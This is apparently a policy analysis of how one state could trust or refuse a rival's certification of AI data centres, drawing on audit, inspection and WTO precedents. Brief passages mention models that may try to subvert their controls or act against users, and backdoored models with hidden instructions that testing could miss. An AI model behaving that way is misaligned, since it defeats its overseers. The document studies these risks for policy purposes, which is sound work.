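People seldom know how many bad sites auditors pass, because finding out requires checking the sites again. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, rechecked plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where those with high pollution potential must hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator.

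Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. But a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, and plants reported paying about 24,000 (roughly $480), so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants around the state's two largest cities. For two years, a randomly chosen half worked under a new system with four changes:

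- A lottery decided which auditor each plant had to use.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from engineering colleges came back unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and repeated a random fifth of the readings.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges rechecked a sample of plants under the old system, without having told the auditors that this might happen. The auditors had reported boiler dust as within the limit at 93 per cent of these plants, usually just below it. The colleges found it above the limit at 59 per cent. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as compliant. The new system cut that by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported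 more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people.

These results are close to the two cases in the invented example. If auditors never failed a clean reading, the published averages imply that they passed about 65 per cent of bad readings under the old system and about 14 per cent under the new one. (A plant has several readings, so the share of bad plants that passed could be different.)

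Pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest but real drop that came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. Duflo and colleagues connect this pattern to the regulator's habit of saving its harshest penalties for the worst offenders, since owners cleaned up when an honest report was likely to lead to a penalty.

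The experiment can't separate the effects of the four changes, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers did not assign it at random. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. For example, a lottery does little good if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements. So A and B would be unwise to copy only the cheapest part.

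Illinois has copied very little of it, because a developer there still picks its own auditor and can switch to a more lenient one the next year. A and B could do better by paying auditors from a joint fund and choosing each site's auditor by lot from a list that includes firms from other countries.

Because there are far fewer training sites than textile plants, it would make more sense to repeat a few measurements at every site than to recheck a fifth of the sites, which would leave eight out of ten unvisited. A harder problem is that A's government may prefer a false report, whereas Gujarat's regulator wanted accurate ones and had a record of punishing polluters. If A does prefer a false report, a lottery among firms based in A protects B very little, because A can put pressure on whichever firm is drawn.

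### The breast implants and the copied test reports

An honest auditor can also be deceived into certifying a fraud. PIP, a French company, sold breast implants in dozens of countries with a European certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a German certification body. From about 2001, PIP filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone gel unapproved for medical use. TÜV Rheinland's auditors announced their visits, and PIP's staff hid the gel before they arrived. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported that unusually many implants were rupturing. By then, several hundred thousand women had received PIP implants. A French court convicted the company's founder of fraud in 2013.

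TÜV Rheinland has always said that PIP deceived it, and French courts have disagreed about whether it was negligent. A German patient argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP wasn't buying enough of the approved gel. In 2017, the EU's highest court ruled that a certification body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test the devices or examine business records unless it had evidence that something might be wrong. TÜV Rheinland could therefore have followed all the certification rules and still missed the unapproved gel. The EU's newer medical device rules require a surprise audit at least once every five years.

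B should insist on all three of those duties for compute facilities. The records would be especially useful. If a site's invoices show 12,000 chips and the auditor counts 10,000, someone has to account for the other 2,000.

A more recent case involved SLG-CPC, a laboratory in Dongguan, China, that tests electronic devices for sale in the United States. It already had the kind of accreditation B would ask for, from the American accreditation body A2LA. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment, had recognised it since 2021. The FCC's *Order Instituting Proceeding to Withdraw Recognition as an Accredited Test Laboratory* (2026) began the process of withdrawing that recognition.

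In March 2026, FCC staff noticed that SLG-CPC had submitted the same test data for different products, and asked it to explain four groups of them. In its April reply, the laboratory did not dispute the finding. It volunteered 21 more product identifiers for which it had submitted "identical reports", and it acknowledged "improperly reused test data". It blamed inadequate review by its staff and did not admit to deceiving anyone on purpose. The FCC tentatively concluded that the deception was deliberate and that 33 reports in total were incorrect or falsified. Its June order only opened a proceeding to withdraw recognition and gave the laboratory 35 days to respond.

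SLG-CPC had supported about 300 applications, so the FCC's tentative total would be around one report in ten. An American accreditor's approval did not prevent the copying, so B may not solve its problem by having its own accreditation body examine A's auditors. However, FCC staff found the copying by comparing reports, without going to Dongguan. B's regulator could do the same if it received the raw measurements from every site. Two data centres should never have identical power readings, for example. But with only a handful of sites, a careful forger could easily avoid duplicates.

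### Whether the auditor is good enough

If SLG-CPC's explanation is true, the problem was incompetence. B's regulator would struggle to tell a careless report from a dishonest one by reading it, but it could test an auditor's skill directly. Laboratories already take such tests, in which an organiser sends the same sample to many of them and compares their answers. A and B could build a mock data hall, plant 20 faults in it (such as a missing chip, an undeclared cable, or a former employee's pass that still works) and count how many each firm finds. The hall would contain no secrets, so both states' auditors could take the test together.

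The score would give B a rough idea of how many bad sites a firm might pass by mistake, but not how many it might pass on purpose, since even a corrupt auditor would try hard in an exam.

Some claims can't be checked against a known answer. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, had extensive access to confidential material at the AI company Anthropic in autumn 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning, and Anthropic had concluded otherwise. Experts on good terms can read the same evidence differently, so B can't treat every disagreement with A's auditors as proof that they are incompetent or lying. This is another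 reason to start with claims that an auditor can measure.

### How American inspectors got into Chinese audit firms

The closest precedent for one rival checking the other's private auditors comes from accounting. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges, wherever those firms are. At the end of 2021, it had never fully inspected a firm based in mainland China, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB designates China and Hong Kong unavailable for audit investigations*. Chinese law restricted what firms could show a foreign regulator, partly because audit papers might contain state secrets. American investors had to trust these firms' reports even though the PCAOB could not fully inspect the work behind them.

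In December 2020 the United States passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. PCAOB's *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* explains that the board must determine whether a foreign government's position prevents it from inspecting audit firms completely. If it does, the securities regulator, the SEC, must act against the companies that use those firms. The Act originally required the SEC to ban trading in their shares after three consecutive years without access, but Congress later cut this to two years.

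The two sides signed a protocol on 26 August 2022. American inspectors arrived in Hong Kong the following month, when about 200 companies faced removal from American exchanges, according to Accounting Today's *Top PCAOB audit watchdog issues fresh warning on China inspections*. The PCAOB chose two firms without consulting Beijing, KPMG Huazhen on the mainland and PwC in Hong Kong. Its inspectors saw complete audit papers, kept what they needed and interviewed the staff involved, according to the business news site TMTPost. Chinese officials, however, said that the papers would reach the Americans through Chinese regulators, who would also take part in the interviews, so each government could tell its own public that it was in charge.

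The first inspections covered eight audits, according to Caproasia's *United States Accounting Board Secures Full Access to Inspect China Firms* (2022). In May 2023, the board reported serious deficiencies in all four KPMG Huazhen audits and three of the four PwC audits. A deficiency of this kind means that the auditor did not gather enough evidence to support its opinion, though the client's accounts may still have been right. The board said that such results were not unusual for a first inspection, but it could not have known about any of these problems without inspecting the firms.

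In November 2023 the PCAOB fined three China-based firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million, according to its *All International Updates*. Two PwC firms paid most of that, and their staff had shared answers to tests in their training on American auditing. Test scores are therefore weak evidence of competence unless somebody supervises the tests.

Inspectors have kept their access, but suspicion remains. In February 2026 the head of the SEC said new board members would look into whether China was gaming the agreement (Roland, 2026, *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*). In October the board's chairman spent four days in China, where he watched inspections in Shanghai and met senior officials in Beijing. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) describes this as the first visit by a head of the board, made as Washington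 was increasing its scrutiny of the agreement.

### Whether B would have the same leverage

The board's chair credited Congress, saying that access "was only possible because of the leverage Congress created", as quoted in Compliance Week's *PCAOB announces 'complete access' to audit papers of Chinese firms*. American officials had reason to praise their own law, but the timing supports them. Access took more than 15 years and an act of Congress, according to an official *Statement on PCAOB's Determinations Regarding Public Accounting Firms* (2022), and the protocol came 20 months after the act.

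The threat worked partly because it was automatic. Once the board found that it had no access, the SEC had to carry out the threat, so China could not hope to talk an official out of it. The threat also worked because most of the companies at risk were private firms that wanted American investors, so they had good reason to press Beijing for a deal.

But China also reduced what foreigners could inspect. Two weeks before the protocol, five large state-owned companies, including the oil producers PetroChina and Sinopec, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They gave other reasons, but their audit papers were probably among those that Beijing least wanted foreigners to read. State A would probably do the same with data centres, moving sensitive work to sites that seek no certificate before opening the rest.

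B's leverage over compute would depend on what A's operators need from B. Companies in A may want to sell their models to B's customers, much as companies want a stock exchange listing, but they could give up B's market and sell at home and in other countries. If a company publishes its weights for anyone to download, B can hardly keep the model out.

B would have more leverage if its companies made the best chips and A could not replace them. B could refuse to ship more until inspectors had visited the site where the last batch went. This leverage would shrink as A's own chips improved, and it would not apply to chips that A already had. If A had nothing that B needed as badly, B could also demand inspections without allowing any in return, and A might reasonably call this espionage.

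The stakes are also higher at a training site than in a company audit. An audit file may reveal something embarrassing about the company, but a training site may hold the most valuable technology in the country, and A's military may use it. China gave way to keep foreign capital available to a couple of hundred companies, which doesn't show that a state would open its leading AI sites for the same benefit.

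If B does have leverage, it could copy the automatic deadline. The agreement could provide that all of A's certificates lapse after a year in which A kept inspectors out of any listed site, without anyone in B having to decide. B should also review its access every year, as the PCAOB does, because a host that grants access under pressure may withdraw it when the pressure drops.

### How to enter a site without taking its secrets

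A will refuse inspectors who might carry its secrets home, however much pressure B applies. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the most developed solution to this problem. Any member can request a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member's territory. The host can't refuse, but it can protect secrets unrelated to the treaty through "managed access", which means negotiating with the inspectors over what they see.

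The treaty lists some of the measures a host may take. The host can remove sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers and turn off displays. It can let inspectors choose a certain number of rooms at random instead of visiting them all. It can limit sample analysis to the presence or absence of banned chemicals, so that inspectors learn nothing else about the plant's recipe. In exceptional cases, it can admit a single inspector to part of the site. In return, a host that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion in some other way.

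Much of this would work at a data centre. The operator could cover the screens and cabling in a hall while inspectors counted the racks. Inspectors could look inside only 50 of 1,000 racks, which they would pick at random. They could check the halt test with a stopwatch and a power meter, without knowing what the site was training. B should also ask for the duty to offer alternatives, because otherwise A could cover everything and still claim to have provided managed access.

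Some of the treaty's timing would not work for compute facilities. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country, and it can then take up to 108 hours to let them inside the site, while they watch the exits. Chemicals leave traces on pipes and in the soil that are hard to remove in that time, but an operator can stop a training run and delete the records in minutes. B would therefore need instruments that were in place before the suspicion arose.

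The precedent is also weaker than it looks. International inspectors have made thousands of routine visits to chemical plants, but no state is known to have requested a challenge inspection. Nobody has tested managed access in the situation it was designed for, where one state openly accuses another.

The treaty also bars citizens of the accusing state and of the host from a challenge team. The host can reject individual inspectors on the standing list, but only before it receives notice of a visit, so it can't use objections to delay the team. A and B could adopt the same rules and send a team from several other countries. A would still worry, though less, that an engineer from a third country was working for B's intelligence service. B would run into the same shortage of independent experts as the accreditation bodies.

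Even a loyal inspector can remember sensitive details, so it helps to use instruments that limit what the inspector sees. Nuclear arms control researchers have worked on this problem for decades, because a detailed measurement of a warhead can reveal its design. Their solution is an information barrier, a sealed device that takes the full measurement internally and shows only a green or red light. Britain and Norway began developing one together in 2007, as an exercise between a state with nuclear weapons and one without.

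The host fears that such a device secretly records the measurement, and the inspectors fear that the host has rigged it to show green. One solution is to build several identical copies from simple parts. The inspectors pick some at random to take apart and examine, the host does the same, and the parties use one of the remaining copies. That copy then stays at the site under both sides' seals.

For a compute facility, the device could be a power sensor or a meter on the outgoing line that shows a green light while the reading stays within an agreed limit. This suits the technical evidence B would want about computing use. A sealed device would be much less helpful for judging whether staff follow the rules on copying weights, because that requires talking to them.

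### What Anthropic and OpenAI allow outsiders to see and publish

Two American AI companies gave outside assessors unusual access in 2026. The assessors mainly study the companies' models and safety practices, and they came by invitation, so their access doesn't show what a rival would allow. But the arrangements are useful as the first working terms for people who must see an AI company's secrets and report to outsiders.

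In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company wants evaluators to be expert and independent, so it wants them to hold no equity in it. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their reports. However, it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. The team works on Anthropic's premises with its equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

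Anthropic had the right to redact, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended heavily on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

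A and B could use the same rule. The certificate's public report would leave out what A considers secret, but the auditor would mark each finding that relied on missing evidence. B's regulator could then accept the halting time, whose measurements would appear in full, and give less weight to a finding whose evidence had all been removed. Anthropic lists information about computing as an example of what it may need to keep private, and B would want that same information. For findings that depend on it, B would have little more than the auditor's word, which makes the lottery and the joint fund more important.

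OpenAI's terms are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Assessors publish independently, but the company can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside the company for four months, with limits on what they can look at, to study whether models try to subvert the controls placed on the models. Transluce has only six weeks on site to review the company's own alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

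OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged "employee level" access, which NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts with the pilot. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the terms did not meet the pledge, made two months earlier. A pledge from A's government to open a site would need to be much more specific, listing the rooms, records and people in advance.

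Apollo Research secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, and soon used it. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that in early December Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. The change might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether the safeguards would detect it. An auditor in A should have the same right, and B should give much less weight to a certificate from an auditor who lacks it. However, an auditor might go to prison for saying that A's security services had closed off a hall, whereas an American non-profit can criticise OpenAI in public at little risk.

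When auditors visit matters as much as how many rooms they see. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like the one behind the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research has an interest in this conclusion because it offers embedded evaluations, but the argument also applies to facilities. A team that visits after training has ended can inspect the locks and count the chips, but it can't see whether staff ignored an alarm during training.

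Auditors who stay for months become targets because they collect many secrets. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they got no sensitive information. A certification body that audited every large site in A would hold the floor plans, network diagrams and known weaknesses of all of them, which would interest B's spies and others. A would therefore want the auditor's papers to stay at each site. But the PCAOB insisted on keeping what it needed from Chinese audit files, because without the papers nobody can later check whether the auditor did the work. A and B could store the papers on site in a safe that opens only with a key from each side.

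## What trade law requires of a state that refuses a foreign certificate

If B's regulator refuses a certificate because it does not believe A's auditor, A can challenge the refusal at the World Trade Organization (WTO), provided both states are members, as the United States, China and Russia are. WTO law imposes no firm duty to accept a foreign certificate, so B is unlikely to lose merely because it distrusts A's auditors. It is more likely to lose because of how it refuses, for example if it accepts weaker evidence from friendly states or gives no reasons. No WTO panel appears to have ruled on a certificate for an AI facility, so the guidance comes from other disputes, mainly over railway equipment.

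### Which treaty applies

The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) covers goods, and its General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) covers services. B does not import the data centre itself, so which treaty applies depends on what the refusal keeps out of B.

Suppose A's factories make servers, and B admits them only if a certificate shows that their remote controllers are secure. The TBT Agreement applies because the servers are goods and the rule concerns one of their features.

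If a customer in B rents computing time at A's site, or pays to query a model that runs there, only data enters B. This is a service, so GATS applies. The company in the example would probably sell its models in B this way. Selling a copy of the weights is harder to classify. A disk that holds the weights is a good, but WTO members have never agreed whether the same weights are a good or a service when they are sent over the internet.

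Goods made with AI raise a different problem. Suppose a company in A exports a drug designed by a model that was trained at an uncertified site. The TBT Agreement covers mandatory rules on "product characteristics or their related processes and production methods", but the data centre's security leaves no trace in the drug. B's rule may therefore fall outside the TBT Agreement and under the older General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which covers trade in goods generally.

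GATT would also apply if B made its chip exports conditional on a certificate. It generally forbids export bans. Its most-favoured-nation rule, which requires a state to treat every member as well as it treats any other country, covers both exports and imports. B would almost certainly defend such a condition on security grounds.

B has the most freedom when its own government is the customer. The TBT Agreement's rules don't cover the specifications a government sets for its own purchases, and the main GATS duties don't cover government purchasing. So if B's army refuses a certificate that B's retailers accept, A will have little to complain about under either treaty. A separate procurement agreement binds only the states that have joined it.

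### What B owes to foreign goods

Under Article 5.1.1 of the TBT Agreement, B must give A's suppliers access to its conformity assessment on terms no worse than those it gives its own suppliers, or any other country's, "in a comparable situation". The rule covers like products, meaning products that compete with each other. It gives A's suppliers a right to be assessed under B's procedure, including a factory visit if the procedure provides for one, but they can still fail. If B's inspectors visit server factories in State C, an ally, B needs a good reason for not visiting those in A.

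Article 5.1.2 bars B from making its procedure stricter than necessary to give it "adequate confidence" that products meet its rules. B can consider the consequences of a product failing to meet them, so it can demand more proof for a server that protects model weights than for a desk lamp.

Article 6.1 comes closest to requiring recognition. B must accept the results of other members' procedures "whenever possible", even if those procedures differ from its own, provided B is satisfied that they give equivalent assurance. B can ask for talks about whether the foreign auditors are and will remain competent, and it can limit acceptance to bodies that A's government has designated. A would struggle to win a case on this article alone, because the duty applies only if B is satisfied. Zell (2015), in *Just Between You and Me*, a legal analysis of recognition agreements, notes that the wording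 is weaker than that of the most-favoured-nation rules.

Article 6.3 of the TBT Agreement only encourages governments to be willing to negotiate recognition agreements when another member asks, and they can insist that an agreement benefит trade on both sides. Recognition agreements are also only one way to make foreign results easier to accept. A WTO guide (2014) includes a list of options from the committee that oversees the TBT Agreement, which also includes accreditation and unilateral recognition.

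Under Article 9, governments should join international certification systems where practicable, but may rely on those systems only as far as they comply with Articles 5 and 6. If B used an accreditation arrangement that unfairly shut out A's suppliers, B could not use the arrangement's rules to excuse the unequal treatment.

### What B owes to foreign services

*Trade in Services*, from Japan's trade ministry (METI), explains that some GATS duties apply to every service, while others apply only in sectors where a state has made specific commitments. The most-favoured-nation duty applies to every service unless a state has listed an exemption. Much of Article VI, on domestic regulation, applies only in sectors with commitments.

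In those sectors, B must apply its rules reasonably, objectively and impartially, and must decide on a complete licence application within a reasonable time. A can also challenge a licensing rule or technical standard that undermines B's commitment. To succeed, A must prove that nobody could reasonably have expected the rule when B made the commitment, which should be easy for a rule about halting AI training runs if the commitment dates from the 1990s. A must also prove that the rule is unclear, not objective, or more burdensome than necessary to ensure the quality of the service, and B would have to explain how a ten-minute halt relates to the quality of a chatbot.

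B has less freedom if it has joined a newer agreement. Its members promise to base authorisation on objective and transparent criteria and to keep their procedures impartial, according to WTO Plurilaterals' *Services Domestic Regulation*. They write these promises into their own GATS commitments.

Article VII covers recognition of the standards that service suppliers must meet to get a licence or other authorisation, so it would fit best if B made a facility certificate a condition for selling cloud or model access. B can recognise certificates from one country and not another, either by agreement or on its own initiative. If it signs an agreement with C, it must give A an adequate opportunity to negotiate entry to that agreement or a comparable one. If it recognises C's certificates without an agreement, it must give A a chance to show that A's certificates should be recognised too. B must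 also announce negotiations early enough for other countries to ask to take part, and it can't use recognition to discriminate between countries.

B must therefore let A make its case, but does not have to agree to a deal. If C let B's observers watch its audits, B could ask A to do the same. B would probably break the rule by refusing even to meet A's officials.

In *How Does it Feel to Be on Your Own?*, Cantore counted 106 bilateral agreements, 16 agreements with more than two parties and 12 unilateral recognitions notified under this article up to May 2009. Many recognise diplomas and professional licences, so they are little help with data centres. Cantore also had trouble finding the texts, because most governments had notified only a contact point. A might therefore struggle to find out exactly what terms B had given C.

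### Whether old commitments cover cloud computing

Most states wrote their service commitments before cloud computing existed. Many of them, including the United States and the EU, opened their markets for "computer and related services", using a United Nations classification from that period. Its data processing category includes "time-sharing services", the sale of time on somebody else's computer. Renting AI chips by the hour fits that description well.

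An old commitment may still cover newer technology. In 2009 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that China's commitment on distributing sound recordings extended to distribution over the internet, reasoning that the meaning of such general terms can change over time.

States disagree about whether cloud computing is a computer service. China licenses much of it as a telecoms service, for which its commitments are narrower, and American trade officials have objected to this for years. It is even less clear how to classify access to a model, because a model that gives medical advice might count as a health service. No WTO panel appears to have settled either question. B should check its list of commitments before it writes a certificate rule, and assume that renting out computing power is the service most likely to be covered.

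If B has committed to opening the relevant market, it should avoid a complete ban. In 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body treated an American ban on remote betting as a quota of zero, which broke the American commitment to open that market. Requiring a licence that A's companies can obtain in practice is much easier to defend.

### How Russia refused Ukraine's railway certificates

Ukraine said it sold Russia $1.7 billion worth of railway equipment in 2013. Russia required a certificate for this equipment, and its certification body inspected the factories every year. In 2014 Russia annexed Crimea and armed conflict began in eastern Ukraine. The Russian body stopped sending inspectors, saying they would not be safe. From April 2014 to August 2015 it issued 14 instructions suspending certificates, and it turned away applications for new ones in three decisions. Ukraine told the WTO that these exports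 fell to $600 million in 2014 and $110 million in 2015.

Some of the equipment had certificates from Belarus, which belonged to a customs union with Russia and Kazakhstan. The union had a common safety regulation for railway vehicles, and products that met it were supposed to circulate freely in all three countries. But Russian officials refused Belarusian certificates for Ukrainian equipment because it came from outside the union.

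Ukraine filed its complaint in October 2015. A panel ruled in July 2018, and the WTO Appellate Body decided the appeal in February 2020 (*Russia*, 2020).

| What Russia did | Rule | Panel | After the appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspended certificates | Equal access (TBT 5.1.1) | No breach proved | Reversed, but left undecided |
| Suspended certificates | No unnecessary strictness (TBT 5.1.2) | No breach proved | Reversed, with no finding of a breach |
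| Suspended certificates | Precise and complete results (TBT 5.2.2) | Breach in 13 of 14 instructions | Nobody appealed |
| Turned away applications | Equal access (TBT 5.1.1) | No breach proved | Reversed for two of three decisions, but left undecided |
| Turned away applications | No unnecessary strictness (TBT 5.1.2) | Breach in part of one decision | Unchanged |
| Turned away applications | Precise and complete results (TBT 5.2.2) | Breach in two of three decisions | Nobody appealed |
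| Refused Belarusian certificates | Most-favoured-nation and equal treatment with domestic goods (GATT I:1 and III:4) | Breach | Breach stands |
| Allegedly planned to keep Ukrainian equipment out | GATT I:1, XI:1 and XIII:1 | No plan proved | Upheld |

The dispute over equal access concerned the words "in a comparable situation". The panel looked at press reports of anti-Russian incidents, official travel advice, statements from inspectors who refused to go to Ukraine, and other evidence about the country. It concluded that the situation there was not comparable to that in other countries, and that Russia had some discretion to put its inspectors' safety first.

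The Appellate Body found the panel's analysis of the danger too general, because the panel should have asked how the danger affected each manufacturer. Some of the evidence placed the armed conflict in Crimea and the Donbas, and the manufacturers were elsewhere. Officials from Belarus, the EU, India, Kazakhstan and Pakistan had visited Ukraine, although Russians could have been in more danger. Russia did not have to wait until somebody attacked an inspector, and a nationwide war or disaster could justify stopping every visit. But the panel had made no findings about the particular factories, so the Appellate Body did not decide whether Russia had broken the rule.

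The finding that Russia had discriminated over the Belarusian certificates stood on appeal. RFE/RL reported more broadly that the Appellate Body agreed Russia had discriminated by blocking market access for Ukrainian manufacturers, which overstates the ruling on the suspended certificates.

On strictness, Ukraine suggested four things that Russia could have done instead:

- talk further with the manufacturers, some of whom had offered private security for the inspectors;
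- ask Belarus or Kazakhstan to carry out the inspections;
- accredit experts who were not Russian;
- inspect without visiting the factory.

Ukraine had to show that an alternative was less strict, gave Russia the same confidence and was reasonably available. The panel rejected further talks as an alternative because their outcome was uncertain. It also found no evidence that the Russian body had ever used foreign authorities or foreign experts in this way. The Appellate Body left these conclusions in place.

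Russia's own rules allowed inspections without a visit if the previous inspection had found no faults and no customer had complained. The panel wanted Ukraine to prove that both conditions were met for the products concerned, but the Appellate Body held that this was too much to ask at that stage.

A could therefore use B's own rules as evidence against it. If B lets friendly operators prove their computing use with remote meters, A can point to the same method, and B would have to explain why it would not work at A's site, perhaps because nobody B trusts could install the meter. The ruling also bears on B's fear that A's security services control the auditors. A law that lets those services give secret orders to any auditor in A applies nationwide, but it affects every site there. B would have a better case than Russia did, provided that it explained how the law affected the particular certificate.

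### Whether B can recognise only its allies

GATT requires B to extend any advantage it gives to one country's products "immediately and unconditionally" to like products from every other member. If B accepts certificates from auditors in C and A demands the same treatment for its own auditors' certificates, scholars disagree about how far the demand would succeed.

Zell argues that the advantage B gives C is recognition of procedures of a certain quality, so A can claim the same advantage only by asserting that its procedures are as good. On this reading, B can sign an agreement with C without opening its market to every auditor in the world, but it can't refuse A merely because A is a rival.

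According to Zell, the legal scholars Lorand Bartels and Joel Trachtman suggest that the GATT exception for regional trade agreements does not cover most recognition inside such agreements. If they are right, B could not protect an allies-only arrangement by putting it in a trade deal with C.

A more permissive argument starts from the TBT Agreement, which encourages recognition agreements and requires equal access only in comparable situations. Maureen Irish argues that because the TBT Agreement is more specific, it should prevail where it conflicts with GATT's most-favoured-nation rule. Gabrielle Marceau and Joel Trachtman pointed out in 2002 that WTO rulings had not given it that priority.

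B's obligations depend largely on what counts as a conflict between treaties. Bartels thinks two treaties conflict when one permits what the other forbids, while Trachtman has argued that they conflict only when one requires what the other forbids. The TBT Agreement doesn't require B to limit recognition to its allies, so on Trachtman's view B would have to obey both treaties.

The WTO Appellate Body's 2014 ruling on the EU's ban on seal products made B's refusal harder to defend. Under the TBT Agreement's rule against discrimination in product requirements, a state can defend unequal effects if they come entirely from a legitimate regulatory distinction. The Appellate Body held that GATT's most-favoured-nation rule has no such defence. B might therefore have a good defence under the TBT Agreement and still need one of GATT's listed exceptions. Trachtman criticised the ruling for creating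 this mismatch.

B should certainly avoid accepting a certifier's certificates for one country's products while refusing them for another's. Russia accepted certificates from Belarus for equipment made in Belarus or Kazakhstan, but refused certificates from the same certifier for equipment made in Ukraine. The only difference was where the product was made, so the WTO panel could presume that the products were alike, and it found a breach. If B trusts auditors in C, it should also accept their certificates for servers from A. B can then keep A's own auditors off its list with much less legal risk, because A's manufacturers can still hire an auditor from C.

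A rule that B will accept A's certificates only once A accepts B's is also risky for goods, because that condition has no bearing on the quality of A's audits. B would do better to seek reciprocity by negotiating an agreement, since the TBT Agreement lets B ask that such an agreement benefit both sides.

B has more discretion over services. WTO course material lists recognition among the main exceptions to the most-favoured-nation rule, provided that other states get a chance to join the arrangement or to show that their certificates should be recognised too. *MFN and the GATS* suggests that the interpretation of Article VII may well determine how far selective recognition is compatible with equal treatment. Cantore sees recognition agreements as steps towards more open trade, because outsiders can ask to join. That argument is less convincing between rivals, because B could negotiate with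 A and still agree to nothing.

A 2016 case may also help B. Panama challenged the extra burdens that Argentina imposed on service suppliers from countries that did not share tax information with it. A panel found that Argentina had broken the most-favoured-nation rule, but the Appellate Body overturned the finding because the panel had not properly established that the suppliers were alike. B might draw up a similar list of countries that keep independent auditors out of their data centres. Such a list could still be unlawful, but A would have to prove that services from uninspected and inspected sites were alike.

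### Banning goods because of the AI behind them

B might also ban goods because of how a company developed the AI behind them, as described in a proposal for an international AI organisation. Three products from A could all be connected to a model trained at an uncertified site: a household robot that runs the model, a drug that the model designed, and a chair from a company whose accountants use the model.

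B's strongest case concerns the robot. Someone who broke into the training site could have altered the model, and the altered model would operate in homes in B. B can argue that the site's security affects the product itself, which would bring the rule under the TBT Agreement. A would reply that B could test the robot instead. But a test can miss a hidden instruction that takes effect only in rare circumstances, so B could reasonably want evidence about the training site as well.

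The drug is a harder case because two identical pills may come from different models. In the seal case, the Appellate Body held that a production method must have a sufficient connection to a product's characteristics to count as "related" to them. A data centre's locks have no obvious connection to a pill's characteristics. If GATT applies instead, B's import ban breaks the general rule against such bans unless an exception covers it, such as the one for measures necessary to protect human life or health.

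Trade tribunals have become more open to bans based on foreign production methods. In the early 1990s, two panels under the old GATT system rejected American bans on tuna from countries whose fishing methods killed dolphins, although governments never adopted the reports. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body considered an American ban on shrimp from countries that the United States had not certified as protecting sea turtles. It accepted that conserving turtles could justify such a ban, but found that the United States had applied it unfairly. American officials had demanded essentially the same programme everywhere, negotiated seriously with only some countries, and given rejected countries no formal hearing or written reasons.

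The United States then agreed to accept comparably effective programmes, and it made serious efforts to negotiate with the countries that had complained. In 2001 the Appellate Body accepted the revised measure without requiring the negotiations to succeed.

B could follow that example by accepting any method of halting a training run that protects people as well as B's own method does, and by offering talks to both A and C. It would also have to apply the ban to drugs from C and from its own companies. The EU failed on this kind of point in the seal case, where the Appellate Body accepted that concern for animal welfare could justify a ban but found that the EU had applied an exception for Inuit hunts unfairly.

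Even a fair ban on the drug would be difficult to defend as necessary. The drug company may account for a tiny share of the model's use, so blocking the drug's sale in B would put little pressure on the operator to improve security. Patients in B would lose access to the drug. The shrimp ban was more closely connected to its purpose, because the boats that caught the shrimp also drowned the turtles.

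A ban on the chair would almost certainly fail. If B banned the products of every company in A that used the model for anything, it would boycott much of A's economy for a very small gain in security. Customs officers can't tell from a pill or a chair which model somebody used, so B would depend on declarations from companies in A and need a way to audit those too.

B could restrict trade less by letting sellers label a product as designed with AI from a certified site and leaving the choice to customers. Labelling rules can fall under the TBT Agreement even when they concern a production method, as the Appellate Body found for American "dolphin-safe" labels on tuna. If the Agreement applied, B would have to hold A's products to the same standard of proof as everyone else's.

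### How B could refuse A's certificate

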